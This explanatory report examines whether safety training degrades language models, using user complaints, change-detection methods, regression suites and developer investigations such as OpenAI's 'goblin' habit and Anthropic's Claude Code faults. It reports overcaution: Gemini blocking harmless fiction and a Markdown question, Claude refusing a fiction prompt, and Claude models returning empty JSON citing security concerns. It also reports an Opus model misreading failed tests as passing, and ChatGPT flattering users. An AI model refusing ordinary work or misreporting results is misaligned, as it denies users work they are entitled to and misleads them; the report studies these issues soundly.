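In the spring and summer of 2023, many users said OpenAI's GPT-4 had become lazier or less intelligent. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at the company, denied it and suggested that people who used the model more heavily were noticing faults that had always been there.

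Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the complaint on the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of the model's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. When they tried non-prime numbers, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". A model that gives the same answer every time can score nearly 100% or nearly 0% on such a test without being able to recognise primes. The programming result was also misleading, because the test counted the June version's code as broken when it had formatting marks around it.

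Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a given prompt). The study showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. A change in behaviour can still be a real loss for users. If a business's software automatically ran code written by GPT-4, the software would have stopped working in June, even if the code was as good as before.

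The reply didn't settle the matter either, because Chen and colleagues later revised their test to include numbers that weren't prime, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They traced part of the decline to the June version responding less to instructions to reason step by step.

The study did find that GPT-4 became more cautious with sensitive questions. The share it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and its refusals became much shorter. But the model was supposed to refuse many of these questions, so the drop doesn't show much about how it handled benign prompts. The evidence in this dispute confirms that GPT-4 changed, as users said, but not that safety training made its ordinary answers worse.

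### The protest over GPT-4o

In January 2026, OpenAI said it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users protested. During a live interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman, a host of the TBPN podcast said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the protesters found GPT-5.2 cold and partly blamed safety measures that detect possible health concerns and discourage attachment to the chatbot.

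The volume of protest shows how much some people cared, but it doesn't measure how many people lost something. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, the number would be closer to 900,000. Even if 5,000 different people had written in the podcast's chat, they would have been 5% of the estimated 100,000 GPT-4o users and 0.005% of the 100 million daily ChatGPT users.

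The protesters' loss was real in one sense, because OpenAI took away a product they relied on, but this differs from an unannounced drop in quality. OpenAI had also withdrawn a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of its flattery, and discouraging emotional dependence was an intended change. Their preference for GPT-4o therefore can't settle whether GPT-5.2 gave worse answers. Earlier success may also have encouraged the protesters. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

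### Gemini's disputed rating

The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes a backlash after Google updated its Gemini app around 26 August 2026. Users said the app now blocked harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown. According to MWM, an app-tracking company cited in the article, the app's Google Play rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

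The figure is unlikely to be the average of all the app's ratings. In the summer, according to AppGoblin, the app had 40.7 million ratings and received about 646,000 new ones a week. Even if every new rating had one star, the number needed to lower an average of 4.66 to 3.86 would be:

40.7 million × (4.66 − 3.86) ÷ (3.86 − 1) ≈ 11.4 million ratings

At the summer rate, that would take almost 18 weeks, but the article appeared less than two weeks after the update. The calculation can't rule out a fall in the rating Google Play displays, because Google gives recent ratings more weight and doesn't publish the formula.

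An earlier report from the same company suggests what the August figure might measure. MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* (2026) says that Gemini's iPhone rating fell from 3.66 to 2.87 after an update on 3 June. But ClickYourApp put the App Store rating at 4.7 a few days before that update, and AppFollow's *Google Gemini* still lists 4.7, from 2.27 million ratings, on a page that gives the last update as 23 September. MWM's number therefore can't be the overall store rating. It may be the average rating in recent written reviews, which unhappy users are probably more likely to leave. If the August figure is the same kind of average, the reviews became more negative, but the fall in the store rating remains unconfirmed.

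The timing is also hard to interpret. On 6 August, before the update, *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (Shapiro, 2026) reported complaints about endless loops of text, lost context and replies in the wrong language. In October, Google removed its Pro models from the $4.99-a-month plan, according to *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026). Subscribers to that plan could get worse answers even though none of the models had changed.

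Days later, the website Android Authority asked readers to vote on whether Gemini had got worse. The article inviting them to vote, *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026), mentioned the new limits and called the author's own experience with the assistant "horrendous". *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported that more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months. People with a grievance had more reason to vote, and the first article had mentioned several grievances.

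Some of the reports would be easy to test. Google could check whether the app blocks a question about Markdown, and compare ratings from before and after 26 August by app version. If the app blocks the question, the cause might be a separate filter that inspects messages rather than the model's safety fine-tune.

### What makes a complaint credible

A complaint is more useful when it includes details that a developer can check. In the September posts collected by The AI Downside, "absolutely horrendous" could refer to almost anything. Another user reported a failure that Anthropic could try to reproduce, in which an Opus model ran a set of software tests, searched the output for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that had failed.

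Reproducing a fault takes more than one attempt. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious claims. The model refused, even after Grush explained that the story was fiction, but it helped without objection when given the same prompts in a new conversation. One refusal in two attempts is compatible with a true refusal rate between about 1% and 99%. By the usual sample-size rule, showing that an update had raised the rate from 10% to 40% would take about 29 attempts on each version.

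Testers can also wrongly dismiss a complaint if they run too few tests. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter tested users' claim that ChatGPT was still sycophantic and got a different result in five tests. If a model flatters people in 20% of its answers, five tests will show no flattery about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

When a complaint includes a date, the model's developer can match it to a change. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reports an example from 2025. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was building a service for survivors of sexual violence. Darcy noticed that the settings for Gemini's safety filters stopped working after Google released a preview version on a Tuesday. The report names the person, the version, the day and the setting, so Google could try the same requests on the old and new versions.

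Grush's explanation for Claude's behaviour is harder to check. Grush suspected that Anthropic had strengthened its safety measures after a dispute with the US government. Grush found newer models more resistant than older ones, but didn't count refusals for each model. Of the 168 readers who voted in the article's poll, 36% found Claude much too preachy and 39% had seen no problem.

Complaints are stronger evidence when people make them independently. A hundred people who each describe the same new fault before any news report provide much more evidence than a hundred replies to a popular post, which may amount to little more than one observation. The developer can separate the effects of publicity and an update better than outsiders can, because it knows which version each person was using. When an update reaches users gradually, the developer can compare complaints from people who have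 the new version with complaints from those who don't. If both groups complain equally often, publicity is a more likely cause than the update.

In the earlier example, the odds of a real loss are 1 to 9 before any complaints. A surge in complaints is four times as likely after a bad update, so it raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. Users may also post prompts on which the new version fails more often than the old one. If the developer can confirm this for half of all real losses but only 5% of false alarms, a confirmation is ten times as likely when the loss is real. If it is also independent of the surge, it raises the odds to 40 to 9, or about 82%. Without that confirmation, a news article that only repeats the original posts would leave the odds at 4 to 9.

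## What can outside customers and researchers detect?

An outsider who suspects that a model has declined needs to find out whether it has changed, whether it is worse, and whether safety training was the reason. These questions often require different tools.

| Evidence | Has it changed? | Is it worse? | Was safety training the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change detector, which compares a model's outputs from two periods | Yes | No | No |
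| Regression suite, a fixed set of the customer's own prompts with pass marks | Only if the change affects those prompts | Yes, on those prompts | No |
| Pinned old and new versions | Yes | Yes, if the customer tests both | No |
| Release notes | If the provider announces it | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Open checkpoints trained with and without safety data | Yes | Yes, if researchers test both | Yes, for that model |

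### How log-probability tracking works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes in a model with a very short prompt:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates.
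2. Repeat the request many times, because the numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing.
3. Average each candidate token's log probability over one period, then over a later period. If a response leaves out a candidate, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Calculate the distance between the two periods.
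5. Run a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the distance.

The distance is:

distance = Σ |average before − average after| ÷ number of candidate tokens

Suppose two candidates have average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 in one week and −0.62 and −1.10 in the next. The distance is (0.12 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.11. For the permutation test, a program mixes the responses from both weeks, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If the model hasn't changed, it shouldn't matter which week a response came from, so many random splits should give a distance of at least 0.11. If only 3 of 1,000 splits do, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed.

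To test the method, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. They scored each detector by how often it gave a changed model a larger distance than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and a small benchmark of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain, but log-probability tracking is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, taking one sample an hour for a year costs $0.14, compared with $332 for the benchmark.

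The method could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. A full safety fine-tune has far more steps, so the method would probably detect it. The method was much less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

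Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. They asked some providers about the earlier cases, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text.

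This method needs log probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded returned log probabilities.

### Detecting changes from the answers alone

A February 2026 method by some of the same researchers needs only the model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Breaking a tie takes only a tiny change in the model, and a low temperature makes the effect easy to see. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among candidates:

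odds of A over B = exp((score of A − score of B) ÷ temperature)

If an update raises A's score by 0.01 above B's, the odds of the model picking A over B at a temperature of 1 are 1.01 to 1, which is almost impossible to tell from a tie. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds are exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, so the model nearly always picks A.

To find border inputs, the program sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then later collects three new answers to each and compares them with the recorded ones. This method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. It was tested on a larger set of altered models than the 2025 study used. Most of the extra cost comes from sending 15 requests an hour instead of one.

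Over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

On some leading models, neither of these methods works in its standard form. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature.

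The older method in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares longer answers and works at ordinary temperatures. It collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources and counts the matching positions in each pair of answers. If answers match more within a source than between sources, the two sources are probably serving different models. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower numerical precision. It did worse on the subtler changes in the 2025 comparison, scoring 0.670 at $146 a year.

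Model equality testing can also compare a commercial endpoint with the original weights of an open model, so it can detect a difference that has existed from the start. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model only on programming examples, and the test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. The training had therefore affected a different kind of task, though not necessarily for the worse.

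### Changed but not worse

A change detector can't show whether a model got better or worse. Log-probability tracking uses absolute differences, so an improvement and a decline can give the same distance. Even the algebra benchmark's score of 0.878 counts changes in either direction. The response to the prompt "x" contains nothing, such as a recipe or summary, whose quality could be judged.

Some detected changes don't involve a new model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that sends 800 short requests per check. In December 2025 the detector flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

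Larger changes in output don't reliably mean larger losses either. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on programming problems, the distance between their answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Two endpoints could both fail almost every problem in very different ways, one with plausible but incorrect code and the other with nonsense.

An outsider has to score a model's answers to find out whether it is worse. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. Most versions used less precise numbers to save computing power, and none involved safety training.

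| Version | Answers that changed between right and wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| Less precise weights (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| Less precise attention (KV-FP8) | 9.0% | −0.79 |

The last two versions changed their answers almost equally often, but only one got worse. The researchers identify the decline with a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For KV-FP8, the published percentages imply that about 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If the model were no worse, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this unfavorable would occur less than twice in 100,000 tries.

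The paper says that the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 percentage points, and gives the example of a larger Llama model tested on about 20,000 questions. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. Three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and the study checked 17 model variants, so a borderline result could easily arise by chance.

Few customers have 20,000 questions with known answers. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions that the old model always or never gets right, since results on these rarely change. This nearly halved one benchmark and kept about 89% of the changed answers for KV-FP8. But the shorter test could miss excess caution. A safety fine-tune might make a model refuse an easy medication question that it used to answer correctly every time, and that question would have been removed.

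### Regression suites

A customer can check whether an update harms its own product without using a general benchmark. It can write a regression suite, a fixed set of prompts with checks on the answers, and run it before adopting a new version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that customers first write down what the model must do, then group the prompts by the kind of failure they could reveal. For example, a company that uses a model to write software might require over 95% of the model's database code to pass tests and all of its data files to have a valid format. A person reviews any update that fails either requirement, even if its average score has improved.

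In an April 2026 study, Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON files (JSON is a text format for exchanging data between programs) and cited security concerns. On a prompt with missing data, the older Haiku 3.5 produced the file. An empty file could break a program that expected data but still pass a check that only tested for valid JSON.

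The researchers wrote only 25 prompts and ran each one three to five times by hand in Claude's web interface. They describe the failures without giving rates, so the study can't show how often these models return empty files. The stated concern suggests that caution played a part, but a model's explanation of its own answer isn't reliable evidence about its training. The models also differ in much more than safety data, and the researchers acknowledge that outsiders can't tell whether a change came from new weights, safety policies, the serving system or chance.

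Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function written by Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They say this suggests an unannounced infrastructure change, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation. If Sonnet 4's code fails a test one time in five, a pass followed by a failure will happen 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2).

Customers can avoid this problem by running each prompt more times. To be 95% confident that a model passes a prompt at least 95% of the time, a customer needs 59 runs without a failure.

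Like other automated checks, a regression suite detects only the faults that its author thought to look for.

### What pinned versions and release notes add

If model versions are pinned, a customer can send the same prompts to the old and new models and use the paired test above. Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and that from the 4.6 generation onwards this includes IDs without a date. Some model names switch to newer models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest", which follows the model used in ChatGPT, switched in August, October and November 2026. The changelog entries give the dates but don't describe how the model's behaviour changed.

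Pinned versions also expire. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialized ones such as chat versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. The chat version of GPT-5.2 had a shutdown date of 10 August 2026, so most outsiders can no longer measure how preachy it was. ChatGPT app users can get less notice. GPT-4.5 left the app after 30 days' notice, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026). Customers who want to compare models later need to save many answers to their own prompts while the old version is still available.

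A model can give worse answers without being retrained if the software around it has a fault. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug that made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised affected customers to rerun their tests. The bug was in how the system encoded images and was unrelated to safety training. Customers who tested only the new models' text answers would have missed it. Anyone who did find the decline might have blamed the models' training until OpenAI published the cause.

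Release notes like this one can identify a cause that no outside test could isolate, but only if the provider finds the fault and chooses to disclose it. Outsiders can test for an effect of safety data themselves only on open models. Olmo 3's checkpoints let them compare training stages, and the two versions of Tulu 3 let them isolate the effect of the safety data, but a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't use either to find out why a closed model had changed.

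## How is a vague complaint traced to its cause?

A developer can look for a cause in places that outsiders can't see, including its usage logs, training rewards and unreleased checkpoints. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tracing a vague complaint to its cause. Neither quality loss came from safety training, but the same steps would help find one that did.

### OpenAI's goblins

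After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A program can't count overfamiliarity, so the company looked for specific verbal tics, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers and asked colleagues to check both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

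OpenAI didn't find the 175% rise in mentions of "goblin" alarming at the time. The word was appearing 2.75 times as often, but if it had started at one answer in 100,000, it would still appear in fewer than three in 100,000. The counts also didn't show that users were referring to goblins when they called the model overfamiliar.

Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option gave the model hidden instructions to act as a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The difference in mentions per answer is:

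(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

The instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of the mentions of goblins, but not why they increased from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected a training reward. It compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because a fantasy story may call for goblins and also earn a different reward than an answer to a tax question. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with the creature words.

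A reward unrelated to creatures would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour creatures by chance about 1.3% of the time.

### How a rewarded habit spreads

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. For example, if the rate tripled from 1% to 3% in Nerdy answers, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03% elsewhere.

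Developers can spread a habit further when they reuse a model's answers as training examples. The reward makes goblins more common, some answers that mention them enter the supervised fine-tuning data, and the next model learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so simply counting animal names would have exaggerated the problem.

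In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the habit in small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers that always mentioned a goblin, with the same system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) in every example. Then they measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under others.

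The habit spread much less when the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. The goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, and that training spreads more widely when the training prompt brings out something close to that default. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. Across four trained habits, those trained under prompts that moved the state farther tended to stay more strongly tied to their training prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

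These results support only part of OpenAI's account, since the Nerdy sentence alone caused little spread. But earlier training made a large difference. When a fresh model learned the goblin habit under a specific persona, it mentioned goblins in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. A model that had already learned the habit without a system prompt mentioned them in 46% of answers under those prompts, and the same persona training raised this to 68%. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, so they may be more like the second model.

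A habit learned from a safety reward could in principle spread the same way, in addition to any damage from conflicting gradients. If a developer rewards reassuring openings in conversations about self-harm, the model might start to use them with people who complain about a bad date, and some of those answers might become training examples for the next model. Safety training under a generic prompt would be closer to the helpful-assistant case, where the habit spread widely. But Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt, not the subject of the conversation, so their results don't show whether the pattern holds when the context is only implied by the conversation.

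OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The drop confirms that Nerdy answers had contained many of them, but doesn't show whether the reward had caused the habit. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to tell Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong, but the clearest test would be to train the same model again without the reward, and OpenAI doesn't report doing that.

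### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, said it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, whose weights had not changed.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Where it did damage |
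|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sessions that used the default |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep text short | 16 April | 20 April | Coding tasks under the new instructions |

The first change lowered reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic made it because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. The second change was meant to make resuming an idle session faster and cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer,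 unless the task needed more detail.

These faults overlapped, so they looked like one general decline. A user who had set the effort to high by hand but often left sessions idle would have had trouble from 26 March to 10 April, while one who kept the default and never took a long break would have had trouble from 4 March to 7 April. Both would then have had several normal days before the new instruction arrived. They would have disagreed about when the decline began, what it looked like and whether it was over.

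Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems, for reasons that differed with each change. Anthropic had measured a slight loss from the first change, which lowered effort, and accepted it in exchange for speed, but it underestimated how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that internal testing caught none of the three issues.

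The bug was harder to find. A test that starts every task in a new session can't trigger it, many employees used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. But the conditions that triggered the bug were common for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open sessions that had been idle for an hour or more, and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones.

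The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of tests. During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, removing individual lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each, with a wider set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

A search over many lines and tests will turn up some drops by chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many questions this test had. By the usual rule, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,800 answers from each version. Having both versions answer the same questions typically reduces that to roughly 1,300. Finding the drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

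Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If two lines both demand short answers, removing only one may change nothing. A second such line might explain a user's report, cited by InfoQ, that brevity instructions remained after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", don't appear in the line Anthropic published, so both accounts could be right.

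Users also measured Claude's behavior themselves. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The ratio of reading to editing, unlike a complaint that Claude is "less intelligent", can be plotted by date and compared with a list of changes. Anthropic says users' feedback and reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible.

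### From a complaint to a cause

Suppose users say that a chatbot has become preachy. The developer first needs something to measure, such as the share of cooking answers that contain an unrequested health warning, and can find candidates by reading the complaints. To check whether a measure matches what users mean by "preachy", the developer can compare the answers that drew complaints with a random sample of answers. If warnings are equally common in both, the complaints are probably about something else.

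The next step is to find where the warnings concentrate, for example in one app version, language, personality setting or subject. OpenAI got its first firm lead by grouping answers by personality. Comparing idle and continuous sessions would have revealed Anthropic's bug, but someone would have had to think of that comparison.

The developer can then send the same prompts to two versions that differ only in the suspected cause. If the warnings depend on a line in the system prompt, removing that line should make them rarer, and restoring it should bring them back. Restoring the line guards against coincidence, such as another fix that went live on the same day.

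Changing a system prompt takes minutes. To undo a suspected effect of safety training, a developer has to train the model again.

### An experiment that could blame safety training

The developer would start from one checkpoint and train two groups of models, one with the safety data and one without. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of training steps. Ordinary examples of similar length should replace the missing safety examples, because dropping data can itself have an effect.

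*Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces a loss of safety, rather than of quality, to particular training examples and removes them. As a control, it also removes examples at random. Random removal raised a small Qwen model's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 37.2 to 45.2. The first score has a reported uncertainty of ±7.4, so the gain may be mostly noise. Without the control, a developer could easily have credited a similar gain to the removal of harmful examples.

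A single pair of runs isn't enough, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that depend on a starting number called a seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained identically apart from the seed fail on different jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Ordinary answers could vary between runs too. The number of runs needed follows the same rule as the number of questions:

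runs in each group = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation between runs)² ÷ (difference)²

If scores typically vary by half a point between runs, detecting a one-point loss takes about four runs in each group. If they vary by a full point, it takes 16. These estimates are slightly low because the numbers of runs are so small. Asking each model more questions doesn't reduce this variation.

Raters would then compare the two groups' answers blind, on a random sample of benign prompts and a separate set on subjects close to the safety data, such as medication. Researchers should collect several answers to each prompt to measure diversity, count refusals separately from bland answers, and choose all the measures before they see any results. They also need to test harmful prompts, because if the safety data didn't make the model safer, they would learn little about how much quality is lost in doing so.

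### Has any developer published one?

No developer appears to have published an experiment with all these features, although they have compared different amounts of safety data for years. *Llama 2* (2023) shows how sample answers changed as Meta added more safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares mixtures of safety and helpfulness data by how often the resulting models broke safety rules or refused harmless requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) varies the number of safety examples and reports scores on general benchmarks. None of these measures would show whether a model had written ten versions of the same bedtime story.

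The closest published experiment comes from OpenAI. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard data. The new model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and its scores also rose on science questions (from 71.5% to 76.2%) and software tasks (from 23.4% to 30.5%).

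In everyday chats, however, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. This 80% increase amounts to one extra refusal in about 83 conversations, too few for most users to notice. The researchers acknowledge that the training can make a model somewhat more cautious in ordinary use, but they don't establish whether the extra refusals were mistaken.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness instead. It showed no significant improvement on ten representative tests, which suggests that the gains came from the reward and not from the conversations. A study of quality losses could use the same control. Their experiment still differs from the one described above, because the trait data is broader than ordinary safety data and the error bars cover variation between test samples, not between training runs. The main results are benchmark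 scores and automated grades, which can miss blandness and repetition.

An informal study by Google DeepMind compares training stages instead. Researchers gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models. Each model's two versions behaved much alike on safety tests, including tests of over-refusal, and on 50,000 prompts from real users. This suggests that, at least for Gemini, experimenting on supervised fine-tuning alone might capture much of the effect of safety training. The study doesn't show what the safety examples contribute, because both versions went through the same fine-tuning.

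### What it would cost

Costs for the largest commercial models aren't public, but *Olmo 3* (2025) gives enough detail for an estimate. It puts the full cost of training its 32-billion-parameter Think model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each H100 chip. One run of supervised fine-tuning used 256 chips for 36 hours, or 9,216 chip-hours, which costs about $18,400 at that rate. Eight runs, four with safety data and four without, would cost about $147,000.

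Repeating all of post-training would cost more. Preference optimization adds at most about $2,300 a run. The reinforcement learning took about five days, and if it used 224 chips, as a later extension did, it would cost about $54,000 a run. Eight complete post-training runs would then cost roughly $600,000, a little over a fifth of the original cost. The extension lasted another 21 days, and repeating it eight times too would add $1.8 million.

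The share of the budget depends on the model. *mSFT* (2026) calculates that post-training took 0.3% to 0.5% of the computation for the earlier OLMo 2 models, so eight repeats would add about 3% to 4%. Research teams already spend comparable sums on related questions. The main experiments in *CapTrack* (2026), a study of what models forget during post-training, took about 47,000 chip-hours, or $94,000 at Olmo's price. A developer could save money by testing a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the larger one. In Meta's Llama 3 experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe.

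Detecting a 49% win rate would take people 327 hours of reading. At $30 an hour, that would cost around $10,000, a small part of the total cost.

Outsiders could start with a blind comparison of the two public versions of Tulu 3, which they could do without training a model and which would take little beyond the raters' time. Ai2 offers the version trained without safety examples, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data*, as a free download of about 16 gigabytes. Each version comes from a single training run, so a small difference between them could be due to the random seed. Ai2 also published the training data and code, so a team that found a small difference could repeat both runs with new seeds.
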